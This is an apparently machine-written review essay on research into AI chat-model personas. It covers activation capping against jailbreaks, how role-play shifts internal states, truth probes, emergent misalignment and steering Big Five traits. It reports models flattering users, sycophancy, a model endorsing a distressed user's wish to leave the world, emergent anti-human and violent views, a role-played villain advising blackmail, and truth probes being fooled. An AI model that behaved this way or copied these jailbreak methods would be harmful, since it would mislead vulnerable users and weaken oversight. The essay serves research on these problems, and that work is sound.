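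The researchers tried four thresholds for capping and chose one close to the average projection of the default persona's responses. They applied the cap at layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. They tested it on 1,100 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to break its safety rules. Each jailbreak assigned the model a harmful character. Without capping, the jailbreaks succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same questions without a jailbreak. Capping cut the rate of harmful responses by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers used these same tests to choose the layers and the threshold, so the benefit may be smaller on new prompts.

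They also replayed, with capping, some conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a user believed they were awakening the model, and Qwen had called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The capped model hedged and pointed the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, Llama had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped version identified the signs of serious distress.

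A threshold set in English does not carry over to other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.38 for Swahili to 0.91 for Spanish, and was lower for languages with less text on the web. Sampling noise explains little of this difference. Two separate extractions had a similarity of 0.97 in English and 0.89 in Swahili, and correcting for that noise would raise the similarity between Swahili and English only to about 0.41. Poor translation could explain some of the difference, because a language model translated all the prompts and no person checked the translations.

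The average default activation was above the English threshold only in English. Capping would therefore alter ordinary replies in the other 30 languages, especially those with the least text. Even so, the axes for different languages had similar effects on behaviour. When Yoo and colleagues steered jailbroken replies away from the default in nine languages, a language's own axis raised the rate of harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did.

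### What pretraining supplies

Developers train a chat model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text from an enormous collection, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and judgements about which replies are better. The default persona could in principle come from either stage.

Lu and colleagues looked for the persona components in the base version of Gemma 2 27B. They fed it the chat version's responses, recorded its activations and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model. These similarities are less striking because both models processed exactly the same text. They show that the base model can already distinguish a consultant's answer from a bard's, but not that it would produce either kind of answer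 itself.

Their steering experiment is more informative. They took the axis from chat models, added it to two base models, and had the base models finish sentences such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". The completions then described therapists and consultants more often, and used more agreeable words such as "friendly" and "kind". Gemma also mentioned fewer traits related to extraversion and neuroticism, and Llama fewer related to openness. Neither base model had learned to be an AI assistant, so the axis seems to build on kinds of helpful people already described in the pretraining text.

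Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced when trait directions first appear, using 17 of the snapshots that OLMo-3-7B's developers published from throughout its pretraining. They looked for directions for evil, sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), impoliteness and humour. A base model doesn't follow instructions, so they gave it a description of a man called Alex and a situation to continue. The first usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Directions may exist earlier, but the method only works once the model can write coherent text. The evil direction reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the humour direction was barely usable by the end of pretraining.

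Vectors from early snapshots still changed the behaviour of the finished chat model, although the direction shifted considerably during pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the direction at the end of pretraining.

During post-training, fine-tuning on example conversations weakened only the impolite vector. The evil and sycophantic vectors lost much of their effect in the next stage, which trains the model to favour the better of two replies. These figures measure how much a vector raises the trait, so they show that the chat model is harder to steer, but they don't show that it is less evil without steering. In a second model, Apertus-8B, post-training weakened the vectors less, except that most of the early evil vectors lost nearly all their effect. None of the four traits belongs to the Big Five, and conscientiousness or neuroticism may develop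 differently.

### Which traits are on by default

In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Winston Zeng, Ali Emami and Jinho Choi sorted 53 traits by how two open models behave before and after steering. A trait is *natural* if the unsteered model scores at least 70 out of 100 on it and strong steering adds no more than 10 points. It is *steerable* if the unsteered score is below 70 and steering adds at least 10 points. It is *intractable* if the unsteered score is below 70 and steering hardly changes it, or if the model does not produce the examples needed to build a steering vector.

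| Kind of trait | Number | Natural in Qwen3-8B | Natural in gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 6 | 6 |
| General | 19 | 3 | 7 |
| Primary-school teacher | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| AI agent | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Both models were patient and gentle with children, and resourceful and goal-oriented when given tasks. As clinicians, they had the same six default traits, including empathy and a willingness to admit uncertainty. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged seven of the 17 clinician traits desirable and the other ten undesirable. The seven were the six defaults and an exploratory style of questioning, which the psychologist considered desirable only in moderation.

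The general traits include the Big Five. In Qwen3-8B, the three general traits present by default appear to be conscientiousness, agreeableness and talkativeness, while neuroticism was among the traits that steering raised most. These results fit the calm and methodical default that Lu and colleagues found in larger models. gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, had more default traits and more traits that resisted steering. It is hard to tell why, because the two models differ in developer, size and training.

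Whether a trait is labelled "natural" depends on the questions asked. The agent questions describe a stalled task and ask how the model would proceed, and nearly any competent answer is resourceful and goal-oriented. Zeng and colleagues also steered the models only to strengthen traits, so they didn't test how easily a default trait can be weakened. They used gpt-oss-20b as the judge for both models, one of which was gpt-oss-20b itself.

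### What a role-playing model keeps

The Assistant Axis treats role-play as movement away from the default. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a study of individual features, suggests that much of the default stays behind when the model plays a character. It compared three settings in Gemma-3-4B: the model answered emotional messages as itself, answered them as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog named Poppy), or wrote a story. The researchers collected 42,500 samples, used sparse autoencoders at layers 9, 17 and 22 to find features that were more common in some settings than in others, and steered with each one to see what it did.

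Fifteen features made other speakers more like the default assistant. Some replaced a character with an assistant commenting on how it would play the character. Others kept the character but added habits such as offering help. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the default persona and for each of the four characters. A feature for being a language model made by Google was active in 11% to 68% of the characters' samples. Nearly all the features for the assistant's habits and identity were inactive in stories. The pattern recurred in Llama-3.1-8B, where such features were active in 74% of default samples, 56% of role-play samples and at most 0.1% of stories. None of the 150 random directions tested had these effects.

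Danilov and colleagues conclude that a role-played character keeps a core of the assistant, which a character in a story lacks. But the comparison is confounded because the four role-played characters all answer a user who has just expressed an emotion, while the storyteller does not. Sympathy suits a friendly janitor as well as an assistant, so the shared features may come from replying to somebody rather than from the assistant. Testing a hostile character, or a story told in reply to an upset user, would help separate the two explanations.

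The study also found features that act somewhat like a switch between speaking as a detached assistant and speaking in character. One of them was active in 97.5% to 100% of samples for the janitor, the robot and the dog, and in 45% for the teacher, whose style is closest to the assistant's. In the default setting it was active in only 4.3% of samples, rising to 16% when users were angry and 23% when they were stressed. Some of those replies included stage directions. In ten-turn conversations that began with an emotional message, Gemma switched at once, while Llama started at zero and reached its usual role-play level by the fourth turn. Neutral conversations had almost no effect on either model. These results agree with the finding that emotional disclosure moves models along the Assistant Axis, and they suggest that the change can be gradual in one model and abrupt in another.

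### Is a drifting default still a disposition?

A tendency can depend on circumstances. Someone who panics in a fire may still be calm by disposition if they are calm on most days and settle down afterwards. The default persona fits this description fairly well. It appears without instruction, holds across the tasks that people commonly bring to a chat model, and gives way in kinds of conversation that researchers can name in advance. It can also return on its own. Lu and colleagues used a jailbreak to turn Qwen into a broker of inside information, then asked it a series of practical questions. Its activations returned to the default range, and in half of the reruns the model refused the next harmful request, although it had complied with the earlier ones.

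The same evidence can also be used to argue against a default disposition. If the latest message explains most of a reply's position, the messages may account for what is attributed to a disposition. Almost any cooperative character would answer practical questions like a consultant, so the return to the default may be one more response to the prompt. Ding and colleagues likewise restored assistant-like answers with one short exchange, and their control conditions suggest that the content of the reminder was not essential. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises a more basic objection from the writer Nostalgebraist, that the assistant is a fictional character whom post-training never fully specified, and that the model fills the gaps with patterns from its training text. On this view, the default would also be an imitation, prompted by the chat format instead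 of a persona prompt.

The regression can't show which of these positions is right, because it was run on each model separately. Within one model, only the messages and the earlier conversation could explain any variation, and the same analysis of one person's moods would also attribute most of the variation to events. Psychologists look for traits by putting different people in the same situation and checking whether they rank in the same order in another situation. Researchers could similarly send identical messages to several post-trained versions of one base model and check whether the version that is calmest with a coding problem is also calmest with a grieving user. Versions of one model are easier to compare than unrelated models, because researchers can try measuring them all along the same direction.

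Until someone does this, it seems fair to call the default a disposition of limited range, because the evidence supports it well for everyday tasks but leaves it doubtful for intimate or philosophical conversations. The range may also differ from trait to trait, since the Assistant Axis combines many traits. When a lonely user told Qwen that they would never talk to anyone else, it replied, "I will be with you forever". Qwen had drifted far from its default by then, but the reply is overly accommodating, so a score for agreeableness might not have fallen at all.

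## Telling a disposition from an imitation

The default persona appears without instructions, but researchers usually measure it along directions derived from text generated under instructions. *The Assistant Axis* and *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, for example, compute trait vectors by comparing answers given under opposite instructions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues use "behavioral disposition" as a working definition of a persona and say they don't aim to settle the conceptual question.

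A direction extracted this way separates a model acting agreeable from a model acting disagreeable. It might represent a disposition to be agreeable, or only the process of working out how an agreeable person would talk. A researcher who studied kindness by scanning actors' brains while they played saints and villains would face the same ambiguity. The direction may also track agreeable wording, much as the dialogue profiles of fictional characters tracked their way of speaking.

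### What each hypothesis predicts

If a direction encodes acting, it should behave differently from one that encodes a disposition in at least four tests:

| Test | If the model is acting | If it has the disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the persona prompt | The trait disappears | The trait remains |
| Reword the prompt or the questions | The trait follows cues in the wording | The trait stays about the same |
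| Make the task consequential | The model's talk changes but its choices don't | Its choices change too |
| Examine other internal states | What it represents as true or preferable stays the same | Those states shift to fit the trait |

The first test, removing the prompt, is the most direct because a thorough imitation could pass all the others. Some evidence suggests that directions built from prompts pass it. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that Chen and colleagues used prompts to extract persona vectors, which then predicted how a model's personality shifted after fine-tuning on narrow tasks. The fine-tuned models had no prompt telling them to show the trait, so these directions encode more than obedience to an instruction. However, the traits were evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and results for the Big Five could differ.

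The second and third tests often expose an imitation. *Personascope*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, used four methods to turn GPT-4.1 into Voldemort, the villain of the *Harry Potter* books, and each version introduced itself as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version that had only seen example answers in its prompt refused to help, while a fine-tuned version suggested finding compromising material about the journalists. The wording of questions also mattered. In one test of a fine-tuned persona, a leading question produced the expected behaviour 80% of the time, while an open question never did.

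### What models report and what they do

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, tested whether models behave as they describe themselves. They first gave six base models and their instruction-tuned versions questionnaires on the Big Five and on self-regulation (self-control and the pursuit of goals). The tuned models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic. Their answers also varied less, by 40% on the Big Five and 45% on self-regulation. Training could have given these models a disposition or taught them a fixed way of talking about themselves.

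Twelve instruction-tuned models then did tasks adapted from psychology experiments. In a card game that measures risk-taking, the model is told that some cards win points and others lose them, and it chooses how many of 32 to turn over. In the sycophancy task, it answers a moral dilemma and then gets the same dilemma again with a user's opposite opinion. Changing its answer to match the user's counts as sycophancy. Other tasks measured stereotyping and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

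Earlier research on people had established which traits go with which behaviours. In the models, only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% were in the same direction as in people, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable, then used logistic regression to predict from a model's scores whether it had received the persona prompt. The coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was 3.95, so a one-standard-deviation rise multiplied the odds that the prompt was present by about 52 (*e*^3.95). The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by 1.03 and is indistinguishable from no effect. Across three styles of persona prompt, the sycophancy coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and some of these coefficients were statistically significant, so the prompt may sometimes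 have had a small effect on sycophancy.

The gap is striking, but sycophancy is a debatable test of agreeableness, because a kind person can hold on to a moral judgement when someone disagrees. Broad traits also predict particular behaviours weakly in people, with correlations that rarely exceed about 0.20 (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*). A model could therefore have a humanlike disposition and show very little of it in one task.

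The largest Qwen model, with 235 billion weights, did best. Its associations ran in the human direction 82% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it was the only model whose result was clearly above chance. This could be luck, because if no model had any real association and the 12 results were independent, at least one would still look this good about a quarter of the time. But larger models did tend to score higher. All of these models are also old by now, since the newest came out in the first half of 2025, and the study left out reasoning models.

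Han and colleagues changed prompts rather than activations. They showed that a persona prompt can change a model's self-description without changing its choices. But steering might work differently, and some steering studies report changes in social behaviour.

### When the questionnaire becomes the prompt

Kocielnik and colleagues, including Han, followed this up with 11 models, some of them newer. They compared the Big Five with questions about the specific behaviour they were about to test, such as whether the model intended to turn cards over carefully in a card game. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.40 on average, about as well as they do in people. This average excludes the stereotyping task, where the theory predicts a different pattern. On the same tasks, the best Big Five correlations were 0.06 to 0.07.

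In separate conversations, most of the agreement disappeared. The correlation for sycophancy fell from 0.47 to −0.07, and only 2 of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall. The correlation for the large Qwen model, which had done well in the earlier study, fell from 0.72 to −0.14. A completed questionnaire apparently works like a persona prompt, because the model then acts like the respondent it has just described. The correlation for honesty fell less, from 0.67 to 0.53, so the model's calibration may be closer to a disposition.

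Kocielnik and colleagues also gave the models character descriptions. The descriptions made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of model-task combinations. But none of the nine models that had lost the agreement between their words and behaviour recovered it.

Models' self-reports can fail to match their behaviour even when the questionnaire is written for language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* uses items about things that language models do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. The models' answers correlated at only 0.09 on average with ratings of their behaviour by 151 people. The exception was wordiness, at 0.40. A researcher who validates a trait direction only on questionnaire answers may therefore have found a direction that changes little besides the model's self-description.

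### Does a model in character believe its lines?

The fourth test is to look at other internal states. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, studied whether a model that plays Charles Darwin comes to represent Darwin's mistakes as true. They used the following procedure:

1. Train a logistic probe to separate 800 true statements from 800 false ones, using the model's activations on plain factual text.
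2. For each of 15 historical characters, write false statements that the character would have believed, such as that an invisible ether carries light.
3. Write other false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.
4. Induce the character, put each statement in the user's message, and apply the probe at its last token.

Both sets of statements are false, so truth can't explain a higher score for the first set. The researchers also rescaled the scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1.

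They induced the characters in Llama 3.3 70B with a detailed system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation), with up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the prompt, or by fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. With the system prompt, the model identified itself as the character every time. But under both kinds of prompt, the character's mistaken beliefs scored only slightly higher than the matched falsehoods and did not reach the range of true statements.

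Fine-tuning raised the scores of the mistaken beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43, while statements that were true both then and now scored 0.86. When the researchers had the model assert one of these mistaken beliefs and then objected that many experts disagreed, it maintained the belief only 14% of the time. It often abandoned the belief while still speaking as the character.

A more intensive method had a larger effect. It trains the model on a written description of the character's outlook and then on the model's own reflections in character. This raised the scores by 0.12, and the model defended the character's beliefs 62% of the time. It also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model.

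### Emergent misalignment as a contrast

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after a model is trained on a narrow task. Researchers discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model began to express anti-human views and recommend violence in conversations unrelated to programming, even though nobody had asked it to play a villain.

Sturgeon and colleagues produced the same effect with bad medical advice. Their Llama model gave misaligned answers to open questions only 6% of the time, but its internal representations shifted much further than under role-play. False statements that denied atrocities or praised their perpetrators moved 0.28 towards the true end of the scale, while neutral falsehoods hardly moved. Across all topics tested, the model defended false statements 56% of the time when challenged and used them in later reasoning 82% of the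 time.

They hypothesize that the model already contains a Darwin persona, so fine-tuning only has to select it and can leave the model's knowledge of modern facts unchanged. They think misalignment training instead changes how the model connects harm, authority and truth. As evidence, they report that the direction separating true from false statements turned considerably during misalignment training (its cosine similarity with the original was 0.58) but hardly at all during ordinary character training (0.97). This evidence isn't very strong, because the more intensive character training turned the direction even further (0.40) but affected the truth scores less than misalignment training did.

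The shift was still smaller when Sturgeon and colleagues trained characters with the same recipe and number of examples, so more training doesn't explain the difference. The choice of statements may explain some of it, since the figure of 0.28 comes from the kinds of statement that misalignment moved most, while the figures for characters average over all their mistaken beliefs. A fairer comparison would be to train one model to play an atrocity denier and another on bad medical advice, then test both on the same statements.

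*Persona corruption and role miscasting* compares the activations of misaligned models across many roles and finds that the assistant and default roles shift more than the others. If this holds up, misalignment changes the character the model plays when no one asks for one, as a change of disposition should.

### Can a truth probe settle a question about traits?

A truth probe can't directly show whether a model has a trait or is imitating it, because a trait isn't a statement. A warm person and a cold one may agree on every fact. Steering could therefore make a model callous in every sense that matters without changing its truth scores. Historical characters suit this test because their beliefs differ from the model's, but most personality traits don't involve specific false beliefs that a probe could check.

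Truth probes can also track something other than truth. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They placed both the assistant's true answer and the character's false one after the character's prompt, so that a probe could not use the prompt to tell them apart. A probe's score was how often it ranked a true answer above a false one, so guessing would score 50%. One probe that had scored 90% when each answer followed its own prompt scored 33% in this test. The probe most like the one in the role-play study, also trained on plain factual statements, scored 61%.

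One likely cause is that the probes respond to whether an answer follows instructions. In a separate test, the prompt asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The right answer was given in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, and seven of the eight probes usually scored the wrong answer higher. A prompt that assigns a character also asks for that character's false beliefs, so a probe like this could be measuring obedience instead of belief.

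Sturgeon and colleagues checked their own probe and found that it still ranked true statements above false ones 92% of the time in chat format. The results didn't change significantly when they moved the statements into the model's own turn. Von Klinski and colleagues also built a better probe by adding examples in which the model has to give the wrong answer. It scored 98% when the true and false answers were under the same character prompt. A model in character therefore seems to keep track of what its default persona would call true, which supports the view that role-play is shallow with respect to facts.

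But some conversations do change which statements a probe scores as true. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, replayed a conversation in which a model discusses its own consciousness. Basic science facts kept their scores, but the scores for answers about the conversation's subject reversed, so that the false ones now scored as factual. When the script had two copies of a model argue for and against being conscious, the scores reversed each time the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues attribute this to role-play, because a real change of belief would be unlikely to reverse at every turn. Whether truth scores shift is therefore not enough to establish a disposition or rule one out.

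Preferences are closer to traits than facts are. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B choose between pairs of tasks, worked out how much it favoured each task, and trained a probe to predict this from its activations. Under the default persona, the probe scored harmless tasks 4.5 points above harmful ones, but under an evil persona prompt, it scored harmful ones 1.2 points higher. Adding the probe's direction to one task's activations and subtracting it from the other's could move the chance of choosing a task from about 5% to 95%, averaged over six personas.

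A prompt alone thus changed an internal state that helps determine what the model does. By the fourth test, the same kind of role-play looks shallow for facts but deep for preferences. Preferences seem the better choice for a study of agreeableness, but they still can't separate an imitation from a disposition, because the probe measures the preferences of whichever persona is active.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

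The two hypotheses may be compatible. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this account, as on Nostalgebraist's, the default character is itself an imitation, so a disposition would differ from other imitations only in how easily the character appears, how much pressure it withstands and how widely it affects behaviour.

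Several findings fit this view. Intensive character training falls between prompting and emergent misalignment on truth scores. Gilg and colleagues found that different personas share some of the mechanisms behind preferences. In the Voldemort experiments, a two-sentence system prompt kept GPT-4.1 in character at least as firmly as fine-tuning did, so training does not always instill a character more firmly than prompting does. The default persona also drifts in emotional conversations, as one might expect of a character.

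A model that is agreeable only while a prompt asks for it may use the same internal mechanisms as one that stays agreeable afterwards, but the distinction would still matter in practice because only the second will be agreeable to a user who hasn't asked for it. A direction built from prompts can measure agreeableness in both cases, as long as the researcher reports whether a prompt was present.

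Sharp boundaries between characters would count against the degree-only view. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a few deep personas, including the assistant and the evil one, occupy separate regions that a model tends to settle into and is hard to move out of, while ordinary roles are layered on top of them. One could test this by strengthening a persona prompt in small steps and then weakening it again. If only degree matters, the model should change back along the same path. If there are separate regions, it should switch abruptly at some point, and the prompt should have to be weakened well past that point before it switches back. *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, covers the first half of such a test. After about ten harmless facts about Hitler's life in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B began to identify as Hitler, and its alignment score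 on unrelated questions fell from about 92 to about 53. The change was steep but could still be continuous, and testing what happens as the prompt is weakened would be more informative.

Goals that stay the same whichever character the model plays would be even stronger evidence of a disposition. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a summary of the proposal by Marks and colleagues, leaves open whether post-training also creates goals and agency that don't belong to any simulated persona, and adds that longer and more intensive post-training may make models less persona-like. Gilg and colleagues looked for a preference that all personas share and found no clear sign of one. If researchers found one in a newer model, and it predicted the model's choices better than the active persona did, the model would have a disposition that isn't just its most practised role.

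## Testing whether an induced trait carries into new situations

Psychologists infer a trait from behaviour in many situations, so a steering vector that makes a model outgoing only when the subject is parties has not induced extraversion. Transfer means that an effect carries over from the material on which researchers built a vector to material they did not use. It comes in degrees, from near to far:

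| Step | What changes | Example for extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded items | The words | "Is talkative" becomes "Has a lot to say" |
| New situations | The setting | From a party to a long train journey |
| Other kinds of task | What the model has to do | From describing itself to advising a user or playing a game |
| Actions with tools | The model acts as well as writes | Messaging a colleague or searching the files alone |

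A vector for lively vocabulary could pass the first two steps, because a model can describe almost any setting in lively words. The vector would be less likely to change whom the model contacts or how it divides a sum of money.

### What a fair test holds fixed

The vector, layer, steering strength and choice of tokens should stay the same from one test to the next. If researchers tune the strength separately for each test, they show only that some strength works in that test. Frising and Balcells found that explicit personality cues can cancel a steering vector, so the rest of the prompt should stay the same too.

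Each steered answer should also be compared with an unsteered answer to the same question, because some situations bring out more of a trait than others even without steering. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) tests vectors for writing preferences on summaries and emails. For each preference, it subtracts the score on the new task from the score in the vector's original setting. Vectors for second-person narrative and for headers transferred poorly, while a tweet-like style became more pronounced in the new tasks.

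Comparing steered scores across settings can be misleading because the unsteered scores may differ. Suppose steering raises a score from 40 to 80 in the original setting and from 10 to 50 in emails. The steered scores differ by 30 points, although steering added 40 points in both settings. Comparing the increases avoids this problem.

### Reworded pairs

Zhang and colleagues carried out the first three steps with one sparse feature for each Big Five trait, in a model with 8 billion weights. They found each feature using 500 matched pairs of sentences that cover all six of the trait's facets, or narrower parts. The facets of extraversion, for example, include warmth, assertiveness and excitement seeking.

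They then had a language model rewrite every pair in different words and grammar, and again counted how many of the 500 high-trait and 500 low-trait sentences activated each feature.

| Feature | Original, high / low | Reworded, high / low |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 202 / 45 | 224 / 64 |
| Conscientiousness | 347 / 31 | 349 / 20 |
| Extraversion | 429 / 110 | 446 / 148 |
| Neuroticism | 322 / 48 | 252 / 101 |
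| Openness | 234 / 102 | 208 / 113 |

All five features still passed the original threshold of an 80-sentence difference. Three were about as selective as before, but the difference fell from 274 to 151 for neuroticism and from 132 to 95 for openness.

Transfer to reworded text is the nearest kind, and this test was fairly easy to pass. In Zhang and colleagues' example, "warm, empathetic support" becomes "gentle, understanding encouragement", so a feature for kind-sounding words would also have passed. The test also measures only activations, so steering could still fail.

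### Advice in new situations

Zhang and colleagues tested steering in new situations with TRAIT, a set of 8,000 multiple-choice questions on the Big Five and three antisocial traits. Lee, Lim and colleagues built TRAIT for *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) by having GPT-4 expand 71 questionnaire items into 1,600 descriptions of behaviour and place each one in five everyday situations. Two psychologists checked a sample of 200 items and could tell high-trait options from low-trait ones 97.5% of the time.

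In each question, a user describes a situation and asks for advice. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes an extraversion item in which the user asks how to approach Giana to rekindle a conversation. Two of the four options are extraverted, such as striding over with a big smile and a high five, and two are more reserved, such as approaching calmly and asking whether she would like company.

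Lee and colleagues read the model's choice from its answer probabilities. Zhang and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning and then pick an option, so they could also check whether its advice was still sensible. The extraversion feature moved the share of extraverted advice between 40% and 66%, but the two directions of the openness feature gave results less than 3 points apart. A gap that small could be chance, even if the researchers used all 1,000 openness questions.

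Averaged over the five traits, the gap between steering up and steering down was 17 points. The persona prompt that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison produced the same average gap, so on this test steering the features moved the answers no further than the prompt did. That prompt may have been weak, since Lee and colleagues' prompts produced a gap of about 47 points in Llama-2-7B-chat, although their average includes the three antisocial traits and they used a different scoring method.

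The comparison with mean-difference steering is even less informative. Zhang and colleagues didn't tune the steering strength, and they added each mean-difference vector at the layer of that trait's sparse feature. Those layers ranged from 6 to 13 out of 32, whereas mean differences usually work best near the middle of a model. The experiment therefore can't show whether the sparse features keep more answers valid than a well-tuned mean difference would.

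### One good answer out of six

The way Zhang and colleagues selected features also matters for transfer. Their steering test had six open questions per trait, one for each facet, and a feature passed if it clearly shifted the answers to just one of them. Suppose a useless feature has a 10% chance of appearing to work on any one question. Its chance of passing at least one of the six is

1 − 0.9⁶ = 0.47

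Expert review should have removed many of these false positives. But the rule also admits features that have a real effect on only one facet. Such a feature could increase a model's excitement-seeking without increasing its warmth.

This might explain the weak result for openness. The chosen feature is most active on words such as "unconventional", "norms" and "traditional", so it may represent a willingness to break with convention. Openness also includes an interest in art and an awareness of feelings, and a feature for unconventional ideas might not affect advice on either. Results for each facet of openness would help test this explanation.

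An average over all the questions can hide other failures. If a score rises from 45% to 66%, the vector may have had a moderate effect everywhere, or a large effect in some situations and none in others. TRAIT is well suited to distinguishing these cases because it places each behaviour in five situations. Lee and colleagues found that unsteered models' five answers split three to two for 53% of the extraversion descriptions. Five tosses of a fair coin split that way 62.5% of the time. The models' extraversion thus depended heavily on the situation, and steering the trait should make the five answers agree more often.

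Advice is a large part of what chat models do, so a shift in advice is a real change in behaviour. But it may not show a change in the model's own trait, because advice depends on what the model represents as good for the user. Someone who hates parties can still tell a friend to walk over and say hello, and a model that recommends boldness to others may likewise be timid when it has to act itself.

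### How a role changes the trait

A new situation often brings a new role. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (Nagao, Terao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the role matters by having GPT-5.2 hold ten-turn conversations with another model. In each conversation, GPT-5.2 had one of six personality instructions (none, or a high level of one Big Five trait), one of three roles (chat partner, salesperson in an electronics shop or customer in one) and one of three style instructions (emotional language, rational language or neither). Each combination had 20 conversations per language, for a total of 1,080 in English and 1,080 in Japanese. A judge model rated each Big Five trait from 1 to 5.

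They then estimated what share of the variation in the English ratings came from each factor:

| Rated trait | Personality instruction | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 31% | 25% | 4% |
| Conscientiousness | 7% | 9% | 41% |
| Extraversion | 21% | 19% | 27% |
| Agreeableness | 12% | 7% | 40% |
| Neuroticism | 68% | 8% | 5% |

Telling the model to speak rationally affected its rated conscientiousness much more than telling it to be conscientious did. The salesperson role made the personalities more alike, except the neurotic one. Even with no personality instruction, the model seemed more conscientious and less open in the shop than in casual chat. Japanese and English conversations produced broadly similar personality profiles.

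Some of these figures reflect the experiment's design. The model was probably agreeable and conscientious to begin with, so instructions to be more so could have little effect. The two shop roles also came with a task, buying a microwave oven, which may have mattered more than the role. Agreeableness ratings from the two judge models that Nagao and colleagues compared correlated only moderately (0.50).

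These results come from personality prompts, and nobody has repeated the experiment with steering vectors, but they still affect how researchers should test the vectors. People also behave more alike behind a shop counter than at a party, so a smaller effect in the shop does not mean that the trait failed to transfer. Researchers should compare steered and unsteered models in the salesperson role, and decide beforehand which roles leave room for the trait. They should also check whether the vector does anything that an instruction about style wouldn't.

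### Gains and losses in social ability

For a different kind of task, Zhang and colleagues turned to SocialEval. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SocialEval*, hired screenwriters to write 153 branching stories, and based 2,493 multiple-choice questions on them. The questions cover 32 social abilities, from teamwork to managing anger. Zhang and colleagues steered with the same five features at the same strength, which is what a fair test requires. These are some of the changes, as percentages of correct answers:

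| Feature | Ability | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Anger management | 29 | 52 | 52 |
| Agreeableness | Detail management | 54 | 50 | 37 |
| Conscientiousness | Responsibility management | 45 | 57 | 62 |
| Extraversion | Expressive skill | 41 | 45 | 52 |
| Extraversion | Ethical competence | 63 | 46 | 36 |
| Neuroticism | Capacity for trust | 63 | 61 | 46 |
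| Neuroticism | Creative skill | 48 | 63 | 72 |
| Openness | Rule-following | 58 | 56 | 49 |

Zhang and colleagues argue that these gains and losses match research on people, which finds that conscientious people are more responsible and neurotic people regulate themselves less well. If they are right, one feature per trait reproduced much of what accompanies that trait in people. They had already described this pattern in an earlier paper, *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, so the newer result isn't an independent replication.

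The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table, because SocialEval's ability questions measure whether the model can recognise a behaviour and provide little evidence of whether it would behave that way. Each question has a correct answer, and the model has to pick the reply that displays a given ability. A disagreeable person may know which reply shows good anger management.

Another part of SocialEval would suit the purpose better. The model plays the main character and tries to reach a goal by choosing what to say at each turning point. Chen and colleagues found that models prefer positive behaviour even when it makes them fail, whereas people adapt more flexibly. An agreeableness vector should strengthen that preference, and a vector for low agreeableness should weaken it.

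Some abilities also have very few questions. Steering extraversion from low to high raised the artistic skill score from 46% to 77%, but the exact scores equal 6/13 and 10/13, so there were probably only 13 questions, and four answers account for the whole change.

Not all the results fit the human research. When extraversion was induced, the largest fall was in ethical competence, from 63% to 36%, which Zhang and colleagues don't discuss. They report results for only 10 to 20 of the 32 abilities per trait, and with so many to choose from, some results will agree with almost any theory. Predicting the direction of all 32 changes in advance would be a stricter test.

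The results seem to contain an error. The scores for energy regulation, impulse regulation, conversational skill and persuasive skill are identical to four decimal places for the extraversion and neuroticism features, in both directions. Four such matches suggest that someone copied the rows from one table to the other.

### Generous words and generous choices

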